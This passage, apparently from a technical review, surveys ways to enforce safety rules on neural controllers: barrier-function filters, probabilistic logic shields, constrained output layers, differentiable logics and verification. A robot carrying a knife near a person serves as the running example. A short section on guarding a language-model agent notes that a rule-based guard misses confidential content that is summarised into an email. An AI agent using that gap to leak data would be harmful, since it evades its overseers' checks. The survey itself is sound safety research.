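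Niu and Clark come closest to compiling a logic formula in the ordinary sense of the word. Their software turns a formula of linear temporal logic into an automaton, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving between them. It picks a route through the stages that satisfies the formula, gives each step a deadline and builds a barrier function for it. They guarantee that the robot satisfies the whole formula as long as the quadratic program has a solution at every time step, which it may not if Ann stands in front of the drawer. The automaton's size can also be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though it stays small for several common types of formula.

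Niu and Clark also assume that each atomic statement has a smooth function of the state that is non-negative exactly when the statement is true. A neural predicate doesn't provide such a function.

### Training through the filter

If engineers add a safety filter only after training, the filter changes commands that the network learned to give without it. *BarrierNet* makes the filter the last layer of the network, so that training takes its corrections into account. The earlier layers propose a command and set parameters of the barrier condition, and the last layer solves the quadratic program. Training the earlier layers requires the gradient of the solution with respect to the program's inputs. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that this gradient comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations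 that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem satisfies. It also says that BarrierNet works only if the command enters the equations of motion linearly.

In the example with one knife and one distance, the layer outputs the larger of the proposed speed and −γ(d − 0.5). The gradient passes unchanged to the proposed speed when that speed is acceptable, but only γ receives a gradient when the filter intervenes. Training can therefore adjust how fast the robot may move the knife towards people. Raising γ from 2 to 4 lets the knife approach at 0.4 metres per second from 60 centimetres away, instead of 0.2. In continuous time, every positive γ keeps the knife outside 50 centimetres, so training can't remove the guarantee by choosing a bad positive value. But a real controller acts at intervals, and with one command every tenth of a second, a γ above 10 would let the knife cross the boundary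 between two commands.

*BarrierNet* uses higher-order barriers because motors often control acceleration rather than speed. A command then doesn't immediately change how fast the distance shrinks, so the condition must also include the speed. The tests covered merging traffic and robot navigation in two and three dimensions.

### Testing the violation score

The obvious candidate for the safety filter's barrier function is h = 0.05 − v, where v is the violation score. This function is non-negative exactly when v is within the limit of 0.05, but a control barrier function must also meet other conditions.

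The filter has to predict how v will change under each possible command. When a neural network computes `near(knife,ann)` from a camera image, the engineer can differentiate the network, but still needs a model of how the pixels change as the arm moves. A change of grip is worse, because the score of `gripped(tray)` jumps when the gripper opens, and the theorem requires a smooth function. Part of the problem goes away if the software computes `near` from a measured distance with the logistic curve used earlier, in which the score is 0.5 at half a metre. If the other scores stay as they are, the limit of 0.05 then corresponds to a distance of 75 centimetres. (Doubt about the grip moves this boundary. If the score of `gripped(tray)` falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the knife may come within 69 centimetres.)

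The filter also needs a usable gradient once the limit is crossed. A flat region is harmless while h is positive, because the condition already holds there, but beyond the limit it is a serious problem. If the knife is touching Ann, v is about 0.68 and hardly changes with distance. With γ = 2, the filter would require a retreat at 28 metres per second, whereas the plain distance barrier would require 1. With the minimum as "and", there may be no speed that satisfies the condition. If `sharp(knife)` scores 0.1 and `near(knife,ann)` scores 0.9, then v is 0.1, and moving the knife slightly does not change it. An engineer can repair the logistic case by using the log-odds of `near`, which undo the S-shaped curve and give back the distance, but this replaces the truth score with the original measurement.

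The robot must also be able to remain in the safe set, but the score describes only a single moment. If the knife is 80 centimetres from Ann and approaching at 1 metre per second, an arm that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop, so the knife will cross the 75-centimetre boundary whatever the filter does. The true safe set has to exclude such states, and a network given one still photograph can't distinguish them from harmless ones.

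Errors in perception are the hardest obstacle. If a distance sensor is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, the engineer can add 10 centimetres to the limit (and allow for errors in the measured speed). A classifier has no comparable bound. If the network gives `sharp(knife)` a score of 0.01, then v can't exceed 0.0072 at any distance, so the filter computes a comfortable margin and never intervenes, even as the blade touches Ann. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) discusses some of the results on how well barriers withstand disturbances, but those results concern errors in the equations of motion, not classification errors such as mistaking a knife for a spoon.

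So a compiled violation score doesn't in general qualify as a control barrier function. It can qualify when every changing atom is a smooth function of a measured state with known dynamics, but then it no longer contains neural predicates. A more promising approach is to use the rules and the network to identify which objects are dangerous to which people, and a barrier on measured distances to keep them apart. Brunke and colleagues do something similar with a language model's list of unsafe relations. The barrier's guarantee covers the robot's movement, but it depends on the network recognising dangerous objects in time. If the network recognises the knife only when it is 30 centimetres from Ann, the robot is already outside the safe set and the barrier can only steer it back.

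### Barriers that software learns

Finding a control barrier function by hand is difficult even without neural predicates, and Akella and colleagues call it an open question. One approach is to train a neural network as the barrier function, using a loss that is small when the barrier condition holds at sampled states. The trained network is only a candidate and must be verified, because the condition may fail between samples. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this verification using bounds on the network's outputs and gradients.

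*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids an explicit barrier. Its system, PS2-RL, needs only a small set of states already proved safe, such as standing still well away from everyone, and a backup policy for reaching them. At each step, PS2-RL simulates the backup policy from the current state. A filter permits only commands after which the backup policy would still reach the safe set in time without breaking the constraint. For the robot, this would rule out the fast approach from 80 centimetres, because the simulated braking would end too close to Ann. PS2-RL first trains the backup policy to enlarge the region from which it can recover, then trains the task policy through the filter.

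The tests of PS2-RL used a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a simulated quadrotor that had to stay below 3 metres. In both tests, the target path was designed to leave the permitted area, so a safe controller could not follow it exactly. The errors in the table are typical distances from that path, measured sideways for the vehicle. Each method had 10,000 test runs.

| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: error |
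|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Conventional barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty kept the vehicle safe in every run, and its worst violation with the quadrotor was 4 millimetres. It also followed the path more closely than the conventional barrier function did. But only the tests showed that its weight was high enough, and the low penalty's weight was too low to ensure safety.

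The safety of PS2-RL comes entirely from the filter. When Yun and colleagues removed it after training the quadrotor, no run was safe. When they added it only after training, every run was safe, but the errors were 41–45% larger. Their proof assumes known, deterministic equations of motion, so it doesn't cover a person who may step in any direction. It also requires a starting state from which the backup can recover. The largest system they tested had 10 state variables, and the constraints were limits on position and heading, not logic rules.

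In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) come closest to using a truth score as a barrier. They train networks to estimate the probability that a four-legged robot won't fall within the next half second. One part of the loss discourages the estimate from dropping too quickly in safe states, imitating the barrier condition. A filter then changes the robot's command just enough to keep the estimate from dropping too quickly, and gradients pass through the filter during training, as in BarrierNet. They use the network's raw output, before the S-shaped curve turns it into a probability, which avoids the flat ends that spoiled h = 0.05 − v.

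The half-second horizon lets the score account for what happens next, which a judgment of a single instant would miss. In simulations with pushes, noisy commands and uneven ground, the robot fell less often than with ordinary training or with a learned barrier that looked only one step ahead. Doubling the horizon to one second tended to worsen the results, because the longer prediction was harder to learn and the filter became too restrictive. The filter did not eliminate falls, and Ju and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

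Their treatment of uncertainty would need checking before anyone used it for knives. They train several networks and cautiously rely on the more pessimistic ones, but they also let the filter relax its constraint when the networks disagree. In their formula, the correction can shrink to half its size or less as the disagreement grows, so the filter may do least in the unfamiliar situations where the robot most needs help.

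An engineer could combine this approach with safety rules without making the rules differentiable. In a simulator, where the positions of Ann, the tray and the knife are known exactly, an ordinary Datalog program can label each moment according to whether a violation follows within the next half second. A network can then learn to predict those labels from camera images. The stacking rule would cover stacks of any height again, and the gradient would come from the trained network. The network's output would still be an estimate with no bound on its errors.

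## Blocking unsafe actions at run time

Software computes a penalty only during training. Once the robot is carrying trays, the penalty's effect remains only as a tendency in the network's weights, and that tendency can be weak. In *MultiplexNet*, Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with a DL2 penalty for a rule about groups of related classes. Its outputs obeyed the rule 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a classifier trained without the rule.

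A shield checks or reweights every action before the robot carries it out, so it still applies when training has gone badly or the scene is unlike anything in the training data. Shields enforce logical rules in this way, as filters built from control barrier functions enforce limits on distance and speed. A shield can also guard a network that the engineer didn't train. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) notes that methods that build constraints into a network assume access to its parameters and the freedom to retrain it. The engineer has neither if a supplier keeps the network closed.

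### Reweighting actions by their safety

Older shields reject any action that breaks the specification, so they have to treat an uncertain camera reading of 0.5 as either true or false. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) keep the probability. (Wen-Chi Yang is not the Yang who developed NeurASP.) They write the specification in ProbLog and include the network's policy, which is the probability that it chooses each action.

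Suppose the robot can carry the tray straight past Ann, take a detour or wait. With invented numbers for the actions and their effects, the program is:

```
0.7::act(pass); 0.2::act(detour); 0.1::act(wait).

0.9::gripped(tray).  0.8::on(knife,tray).  0.95::sharp(knife).  person(ann).

0.9::near(knife,ann) :- act(pass).
0.1::near(knife,ann) :- act(detour).
0.5::near(knife,ann) :- act(wait).

safe :- not violation.
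```

The first line is the policy, and the second contains the perception scores from the running example. The rules for `near` model the consequences of each action by giving the chance that it leaves the knife near Ann. The Datalog rules for `holding` and `violation` complete the program.

ProbLog then computes the probability that each action is safe by weighted model counting. The robot is holding a sharp knife with probability 0.684, so passing Ann is safe with probability 1 − 0.684 × 0.9 = 0.384. The shield multiplies the policy by these probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

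π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, π is the original policy and π⁺ is the shielded one. P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy, 0.521 in this case.

| Action | Original policy | P(safe) | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass Ann | 0.70 | 0.384 | 0.269 | 0.516 |
| Detour | 0.20 | 0.932 | 0.186 | 0.357 |
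| Wait | 0.10 | 0.658 | 0.066 | 0.126 |

The probability of a safe outcome rises from 0.521 to 0.615. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the program. Their proof also implies that the improvement equals the variance of P(safe) divided by its mean, both taken under the original policy. If all the actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

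The guarantee is much weaker than the word "shield" suggests, because the formula rules out an action only when P(safe) is exactly zero. Passing Ann is still the most likely action. If the original policy gave passing a probability of 99.9% and the detour 0.1%, the shielded policy would still pass 99.8% of the time. An engineer who wants a firm limit has to add one, for instance by rejecting every action with more than a 20% chance of a violation, which would leave only the detour.

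### Training through the shield

Every step in the calculation is differentiable, so the network can learn with the shield in place. Learning is harder when the shield rejects actions, because the network explores only with the actions that the shield lets through, but the usual update treats them as if they came straight from the original policy. As a result, training may not find the best safe policy even when the shield's information is perfect.

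Yang and colleagues instead apply the update to the shielded policy. They also add a semantic loss, −ln P(safe | s), computed for the shielded policy. In the example, this loss is 0.49. Without it, training could still favour passing Ann if that earned a high enough reward, because the shield leaves the action possible. ProbLog also computes the safety of actions the robot doesn't take, so the network can learn that passing is dangerous without trying it.

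In the experiments, the perception networks were already trained and stayed fixed, so the gradient couldn't teach them to understate danger.

The tests used three simple games, each with an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars while avoiding stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent must keep a car off the grass. The researchers compared their method, PLPG, with PPO (a standard learning algorithm without a shield), VSRL (which adds a rejecting shield) and a variant of VSRL that occasionally lets any action through. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, with five repetitions.

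The table shows the violations that accumulated during training with noisy sensors, rescaled separately for each game. The bottom row shows the average return, or reward per episode, also rescaled.

| | PPO | VSRL | VSRL with exceptions | PLPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
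| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Average return | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

PLPG had the fewest violations overall and gave up no reward for it. But fewer is not few. In Pacman 1, where the top of the scale is 7,000, a score of 0.65 means around 4,500 violations. The researchers also chose the weight of the safety loss separately for each game, picking the value with the fewest violations, which flatters the result somewhat. (They did the same for the exception rate in the VSRL variant.)

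Training with both the shielded update and the safety loss generally worked better than training with either alone. When each was used alone, the shielded update was safer in Stars and Pacman, and the safety loss was safer in Car Racing.

### The model behind the shield

Car Racing is also the best evidence for the most common objection to shields, that they work only as well as their predicates and their model of consequences. With perfect sensors, VSRL had more violations than PPO in both versions of the game (0.84 against 0.60, and 0.67 against 0.55). The sensors detected the grass correctly but gave no information about the car's momentum. A shield that rejects actions using an incomplete model can therefore lead to more violations than having no shield.

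Another gap in the published rules for this game is that none of them uses the sensor the program declares for grass in front of the car. An action counts as unsafe only if there is grass on exactly one side and the car steers towards that side or accelerates. If the sensors detect grass in front and on both sides, the program rates every action as safe. That may be deliberate, since no action would then keep the car off the grass.

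Neither this shield nor a barrier on the violation score protects against errors in perception. With `sharp(knife)` at 0.01, the robot still passes Ann with probability 0.699. The sensors in these experiments were more than 99% accurate on a validation set of 100 simple images, and a workplace camera is unlikely to match that.

Defenders of shields can reply that the model is small enough to inspect, because Yang and colleagues need to model only the parts of the environment that affect safety. An engineer can test the rule for `near` by itself, correct it and run the robot again. This is much harder with whatever a trained policy has learned about distances. Inspection helps with omissions like the front sensor, but not with errors in perception.

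### Looking further than one step

A one-step shield checks only whether the next action is safe. If the robot enters a narrow corridor with Ann at the far end, every step is safe until the knife is almost too close to her, and by then the robot may have no room to turn.

The direct solution is to include future steps in the logic program. In Pacman, this means more sensors to detect distant ghosts, and rules for where the ghosts could move next. Yang and colleagues measured the cost:

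| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | – | – |

Increasing the lookahead from one step to three removed almost a third of the violations, so the objection is serious. With four steps, evaluation took over 27 seconds, and the researchers report no results for an agent trained that way.

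*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that reweights options, which are whole behaviours such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The safety of an option is the expected product of the safety of all its steps. The shield predicts this product with a learned estimator, called a critic, instead of computing it, so the logic program still has to evaluate only one step at a time.

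After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option. If the robot's first step into the corridor is safe with probability 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the remainder is 0.60, the new target is 0.594. Over many trips, the estimate at the point where the robot chooses whether to enter comes to reflect the danger at the far end. The researchers prove that the exact version of this calculation converges to a single answer if every option ends within a fixed number of steps.

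The experiments used LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid. During school time, pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. The larger map also has a military zone that is always forbidden. On the smaller map, the agent sometimes has to repeat its previous move, which imitates inertia. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, with ten repetitions.

On the larger map, a critic trained beforehand kept violations close to zero. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, the option-based agent committed 87% fewer violations than it did without a shield, and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian method. The agent with the one-step shield also committed few violations there but never learned to reach the goal. On the smaller map, where agents with either kind of shield solved the task, the option-level shield led to 98% fewer violations with a critic trained beforehand and 75% fewer with one that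 learned during the task.

In the tuning runs, the Lagrangian agent broke the rules about 770 times on the larger map, so an 83% reduction would still leave around 130 violations. The critic that does so well from the start also needs data to learn from, and the violation counts appear to cover only the training of the policy, not the collection of that data. Any violations during data collection would be acceptable in a simulator but not with a real knife.

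Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and noise-free sensors. If the sensors were noisy, multiplying the safety probabilities of the steps would bring back the double-counting error. Suppose the only uncertainty is a 10% chance that the object on the tray is sharp. A trip past ten people is then safe with probability 0.9, but multiplying the ten per-step probabilities gives 0.35. Also, once the agent chooses an option, it follows it to the end. School time doesn't change during an episode in LogiCity, but Ann can step into a corridor at any moment, so an engineer would want to keep a one-step check running throughout.

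### Several agents, each with a shield

To handle multiple agents, such as robots sharing a workplace, Chatterji and Acar (2024) give each agent its own shield in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. They also extend the method to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly.

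Their tests come from game theory, where "safe" means following a chosen norm. In Stag-Hunt, two players earn most by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone is penalized, and hunting a hare gives a small, certain reward. Agents without a shield settled on hares and earned 1.99 per round. A shield that forbade hares raised this to 5.00, as expected, because it left only one action. In Centipede, where players take turns deciding whether to continue and enlarge a shared pot, shielded agents always played to the end and earned 100.5, compared with about 43 for unshielded PPO agents.

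The grid version of Stag-Hunt is more informative because the agents also have to find each other. The figures are averages per episode for two agents.

| | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stags caught | 0.09 | 12.80 | 77.32 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.50 | 14.25 | 11.07 |
| Reward in evaluation | 16 | 80 | 393 |

The weak shield required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, and the strong one required it more generally. Both also led to more failed hunts, because an agent following a cooperative rule fails when its partner isn't there.

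In groups of five agents, shielding some also changed the behaviour of the others, especially when all five shared one network. A fleet of robots could benefit in the same way, but the unshielded robots would again have only a learned tendency to behave safely.

Chatterji and Acar prove that the shielded agents are jointly at least as safe as the unshielded ones, but they define joint safety agent by agent, and each shield evaluates its own agent's policy. They also state that the method doesn't guarantee safety at every step. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor could both move to the same side if each robot's shield rates the move as safe on the assumption that the other robot will stay put.

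### Output layers that cannot break the rule

Another way to enforce a rule is to build it into the network's last layer so that the network cannot produce a forbidden output. Suppose the robot must pass at least 2 metres to the left or right of Ann's workbench. If x is the robot's sideways position in metres, with the bench at zero, the rule is x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2.

Hoernle and colleagues give each alternative its own transformation. Let g be softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive. The layer computes g(x) + 2 for one side and −g(−x) − 2 for the other. If the network's raw output x is 0, these are 2.69 and −2.69, and both satisfy the rule. The network also learns to choose one of them, because averaging the two outputs would send the robot into the bench.

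The layer accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over linear inequalities, as long as someone first rewrites the rule as a list of complete alternatives. That list can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The rule also has to be the same for every input, so the layer can't enforce "keep 2 metres away if Ann is at the bench".

In the image experiment, the rule required the network to assign high probability to one group of related classes, such as trees. With the layer, the network satisfied this rule on every image, including the roughly one in seven for which it chose the wrong group. It chose the correct group 85.4% of the time, compared with 84.3% with the penalty.

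In *DisjunctiveNet*, Pal and Li (2026) let the rules depend on the input. Their layer finds which rules apply, then moves the network's output to the nearest point that satisfies them. If the raw output is 0.5 and the nearest allowed points on either side are −2 and 2, the layer moves the output to 2, which is 1.5 away, while −2 is 2.5 away.

Fast optimisation methods need a permitted region without gaps, but filling the gap between −2 and 2 would make the raw output, 0.5, look acceptable. Pal and Li therefore record the distance from the raw output alongside each permitted position before filling the gap. They record 1.5 for position 2 and 2.5 for position −2, and the points added between these positions get values between 1.5 and 2.5. The point with the lowest value is still 2, which obeys the original rule.

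If the raw output is exactly 0, the objective equals 2 at both sides and at every point between them, including the middle of the bench. The guarantee therefore holds only if the solver always returns a corner of the region. When the raw output is near 0, a tiny change in it also moves the result 4 metres, from one side of the bench to the other.

The layer took 25 to 29 milliseconds per input in a simulated cooling system, while the network alone took less than a microsecond. That is fast enough for a robot that needs ten commands per second, but not for one that needs a thousand. The exact version considers every combination of alternatives, so ten active rules with three alternatives each could produce 59,049 combinations. A version that treats the rules separately needs less computation but loses the guarantee.

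In the cooling task, the exact version satisfied all the rules, even on inputs unlike the training data, and it predicted more accurately than networks trained with penalties. In a second task, classifying cells by their gene activity, the rules improved accuracy when training data was scarce. With more data, the unconstrained network became the most accurate, although it violated the rules more often.

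*PiShield* (2024) packages such layers for PyTorch, a neural-network library. An engineer can add them to any network, during training or only afterwards, and the package guarantees that the network's outputs meet the requirements for every input. Pal and Li describe related work by Stoian and Giunchiglia that handles combinations of linear inequalities by moving one variable at a time to its nearest permitted value. The result depends on the order of the variables, and preparing the layer can produce a combinatorial number of extra constraints.

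MultiplexNet and DisjunctiveNet take inequalities as input, not Datalog, so an engineer has to unfold the rule about stacks into inequalities by hand. The layer belongs in the controller because in the perception network it would hide violations, as would applying the prohibition like a Sudoku rule.

### When no action is permitted

Strict enforcement can leave the robot with no allowed action. With a 5% limit on the chance of a violation, a rejecting shield rules out all three actions in the example, since even the detour has a 6.8% chance. Reweighting always leaves some action unless all of them have zero probability of being safe. But it compares actions only with each other, so if each is safe with probability 0.1, the robot's original policy is unchanged.

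Ascari and colleagues avoid the problem in their logic program by declaring that stopping is always safe. That suits a car in a simulated town, but if the robot with the knife waits, there is a 34% chance of a violation because Ann may come closer. The engineer would have to provide a safer last resort, such as lowering the tray or covering the blade.

When no output can satisfy all the active rules, DisjunctiveNet's layer switches off and passes on the network's original output. Pal and Li did this to keep training stable with unreliable rules about genes, and they left those cases out of their satisfaction rates. The approach is unsuitable for safety work, because a robot would lose its protection just when two safety rules conflict. It would be better to rank the rules beforehand, so that the software can drop the less important one.

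A backup controller can take over when the main policy has no safe action. *HardNet* (2024) argues that this separates learning from enforcement and often reduces performance, because the policy never learns to work with the backup. PLPG's returns suggest that training the policy through the shield partly solves this problem. Engineers can't do this with a closed network, so they have to accept any loss of performance or find another supplier.

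### Guarding a language-model agent

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as an email program or a database. A logical rule could forbid it to send confidential documents outside the company:

```
violation :- send(D,R), confidential(D), external(R).
```

The reweighting formula doesn't transfer easily, because it needs a probability for every available action. Yang and colleagues restrict their shield to a fixed list of actions, but an agent writing an email can choose any text. A guard would more naturally examine each proposed call and accept or reject it, like the older shields. This needs no access to the model's parameters, so it also works with a closed model. Shahid and Rothe's plan checker similarly applies logic before the agent carries out its plan.

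Ordinary software can check `external(R)` exactly from the recipient's address, but judging whether a document is confidential, `confidential(D)`, may take another language model, and the guard then inherits that model's mistakes. The rule also applies only when the agent sends the document itself. If the agent summarises a confidential contract in the body of an email, `send(D,R)` is false and the guard lets the message through, unless the engineer has also written a rule for summaries.

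## Does a low penalty mean the rule is kept?

A low penalty does not guarantee that the robot keeps the rule, so a guard still matters. The penalty is usually an average, which can hide scenes in which the robot breaks the rule. It also covers only the training scenes, and the robot will meet others. Finally, a network can satisfy the formula in every scene while the robot holds a knife beside Ann, for instance if the network no longer recognises the knife as sharp. Training with penalties can therefore produce the large measured improvements that its supporters cite and still leave the violations cited by researchers who prefer shields or proofs.

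### What an average can hide

The penalty −ln(1 − v) is more than 0.69 whenever the violation score v is above one half. The average penalty therefore limits how many scenes can score above one half, but only loosely. If the average over 10,000 training scenes is 0.05, as many as 721 of them can score above one half. To guarantee that none do, the average would have to be below about 0.00007.

*Extending Answer Set Programs with Neural Networks* (Yang, 2020) reports an experiment in which a network followed some rules perfectly and others poorly. The network sees a 4 × 4 grid of points with some connections missing and has to mark the connections that form a shortest path. It was trained on the correct answers and up to four rules, which NeurASP turned into a loss by computing their exact probability. The rules require that the marked connections form a path without branches, that all points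 on the path be reachable from each other, that the path use as few connections as possible, and that it use no missing connections. The figures are percentages of the network's answers on test grids.

| Answers that | No rules | Path rule only | All but the rule on missing connections | All four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| form a valid path | 28.3 | 96.6 | 100 | 30.1 |
| use no missing connection | 32.9 | 36.3 | 45.7 | 70.5 |
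| obey all four rules | 23.0 | 33.2 | 45.7 | 24.2 |
| match the correct answer | 22.4 | 28.9 | 40.1 | 22.7 |

With three rules, every answer was a valid path, but more than half of these paths used a connection that didn't exist. Adding the fourth rule made the network much better at avoiding missing connections, but the share of answers that were valid paths fell to 30.1%, almost as low as with no rules.

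Yang concludes that adding constraints doesn't always improve a network's training, and leaves the reasons to later work. One possible reason is that the first three rules are the same for every grid, but the fourth depends on which connections are missing, so the network can obey it only by reading its input correctly. The robot's rule is more like the fourth, because Ann doesn't always stand in the same place.

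### A comparison of differentiable logics

Flinkow and colleagues compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics on four kinds of constraint. They trained image classifiers for 50 passes through the data and used an algorithm to balance the constraint loss against the prediction loss, so that a badly chosen weight wouldn't determine the result. Their "constraint accuracy" is the share of test images for which the constraint holds after a small random change. Their "constraint security" is the share for which it holds after the most damaging small change that a search finds.

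Under the first constraint, a small change to the pixels must not shift the probability of any class by more than 0.1. The second requires each group of related traffic signs to have a total probability of at most 2% or at least 98%. The third and fourth are implications. Roughly, the third requires that if the network strongly favours even digits, the even digits other than the correct one must also outweigh the odd ones, and likewise for odd digits. The fourth contains rules such as "if the picture may be a cat, then a dog is at least as likely as a frog".

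Each cell gives prediction accuracy, then constraint security, in per cent.

| Constraint and images | No logic | DL2 | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable output, handwritten digits | 99.2 / 0.02 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 91.0 / 93.5 |
| Stable output, clothing | 89.8 / 0.02 | 79.2 / 58.1 | 75.2 / 86.9 |
| Groups, traffic signs | 98.7 / 63.6 | 98.3 / 88.6 | 98.1 / 94.2 |
| Even and odd, handwritten digits | 91.4 / 25.2 | 91.5 / 72.4 | 90.8 / 99.9 |
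| Similar classes, photographs | 62.8 / 37.0 | 65.5 / 61.7 | 18.7 / 97.1 |

(In the first two rows the constraint is a single comparison, which all the fuzzy logics treat alike.)

Training with penalties raised constraint security in every row, usually by a lot. But some violations remained in every row, and prediction accuracy fell by 6 to 15 points on the first two tasks. The last cell shows excellent security but an accuracy of only 18.7%, which suggests that the network learned to satisfy the constraint without learning the task well.

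The choice of how to compute "and" mattered less than expected from theory. On traffic signs, the four fuzzy logics scored between 92.8% and 94.2%. The product t-norm scored lowest, although it is the only one of the four whose value always rises when one of its parts improves. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong gradients matter more than such logical properties. They doubt that anyone will find a single logic that works best for every task.

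### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests can make a network look far safer than it is. When trained without any logical constraint, the digit classifier kept its output stable for 79.4% of random changes to the pixels, but the search found changes that broke the constraint on nearly every image.

A penalty also teaches the network nothing about a rule that every training image already obeys. Flinkow and colleagues therefore use DL2's search for counterexamples with all the logics. For each training image x, the search looks for an altered image x\*:

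x\* = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises the constraint loss

It finds x\* by repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. The network then trains on both x and x\*. For the robot, the same procedure could start from a safe simulated scene and move Ann or change the lighting until the rule fails.

The search can miss violations, as one published result shows. With the Gödel logic, which uses the minimum for "and", the constraint on similar classes held for 65.1% of random changes but 86.1% of the changes the search chose. A search for the worst case should find violations at least as often as random changes do. The search follows the gradient of the constraint loss, which is often zero under the Gödel logic, so it probably had no direction to follow. A logic with poor gradients can therefore look safer because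 its network is tested less strictly.

### Checking the network afterwards

A verifier replaces the search with a proof. Marabou, the verifier that Flinkow and colleagues use, is sound and complete, so given enough time it either proves that the constraint holds for every variation of an image or finds one that breaks it. They trained a very small network so that the correct digit's raw output would stay above 3 when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. Marabou then checked 500 test images for up to 30 seconds each. The table gives the share of images it proved safe, excluding those that timed out.

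| Largest change to a pixel | No logic | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 55.3% | 52.2% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20.5% | 9.2% |

At 0.4, the size used in training, the search had found no violations in the networks trained with either logic. For the DL2 network, Marabou gave a definite result for 356 of the 500 images and proved 73 of them safe. Because Marabou is complete, the other 283, more than half of the 500, must each have a variation that breaks the constraint and that the search had missed.

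Training with a logic still helped. For the network trained without one, Marabou could prove almost nothing beyond the smallest changes. In a summary of the work, Flinkow and colleagues say that this kind of training yields some formal guarantees, but not strong ones.

Even a score of 100% would show only that the rule holds for small variations of the 500 images. Flinkow and colleagues point out that verifying the whole test set would give no guarantee for an image outside it. A verifier can in principle handle any region of inputs that an engineer can describe, but nobody knows how to write "all photographs of a knife near a person" as limits on pixel values.

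### Proofs over a range of states

Such a description is possible when the input consists of a few physical quantities. In *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) trained networks inside ordinary programs and then checked the programs over whole ranges of starting states.

Their small example shows the difficulty. A network computes y from an input x between −5 and 5. If y is at most 1, the program sets z to x + 10; otherwise it sets z to x − 5. The program is safe if z is at most 1. Suppose y can range from −2 to 2. The first branch gives z between 5 and 15, which is always unsafe, and the second gives z between −10 and 0, which is always safe. Training should therefore push y above 1, but a gradient through the first branch alone contains no information about the second.

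Differentiable Symbolic Execution gives each branch a probability equal to its share of the range of y, here 0.75 and 0.25. It then lowers the expected unsafety by making a branch safer or an unsafe branch less likely. Because it tracks ranges of values instead of single values, it can estimate the worst case along each path.

The tests covered a thermostat, a cart balancing a pole, one aircraft avoiding another, and two vehicles on a racetrack. After training, a separate analysis divided the starting states into at least 10,000 boxes and measured the share in which the program was provably safe. That share reached about 0.8, even with 200 training examples. Networks trained on data alone, and networks trained with an extended version of the earlier method DiffAI, produced safe programs only for the thermostat, and needed thousands of examples to do so.

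The racetrack example is the strongest argument for including safety in the loss. The planner that produced the training data avoided walls but ignored the other vehicle, so the networks could not have learned to avoid collisions with it from any amount of that data.

This method estimates the training loss from sampled paths. Yang and Chaudhuri warn that sampling can miss a rare unsafe path, so a program with a low loss may still be unsafe. Their guarantee comes from the analysis after training, which leaves about a fifth of the boxes unproved. Some of those may be safe, because ranges overestimate what the program can do. The three case studies with published network sizes used fewer than 10,000 parameters each, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

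### A loss for rules about time

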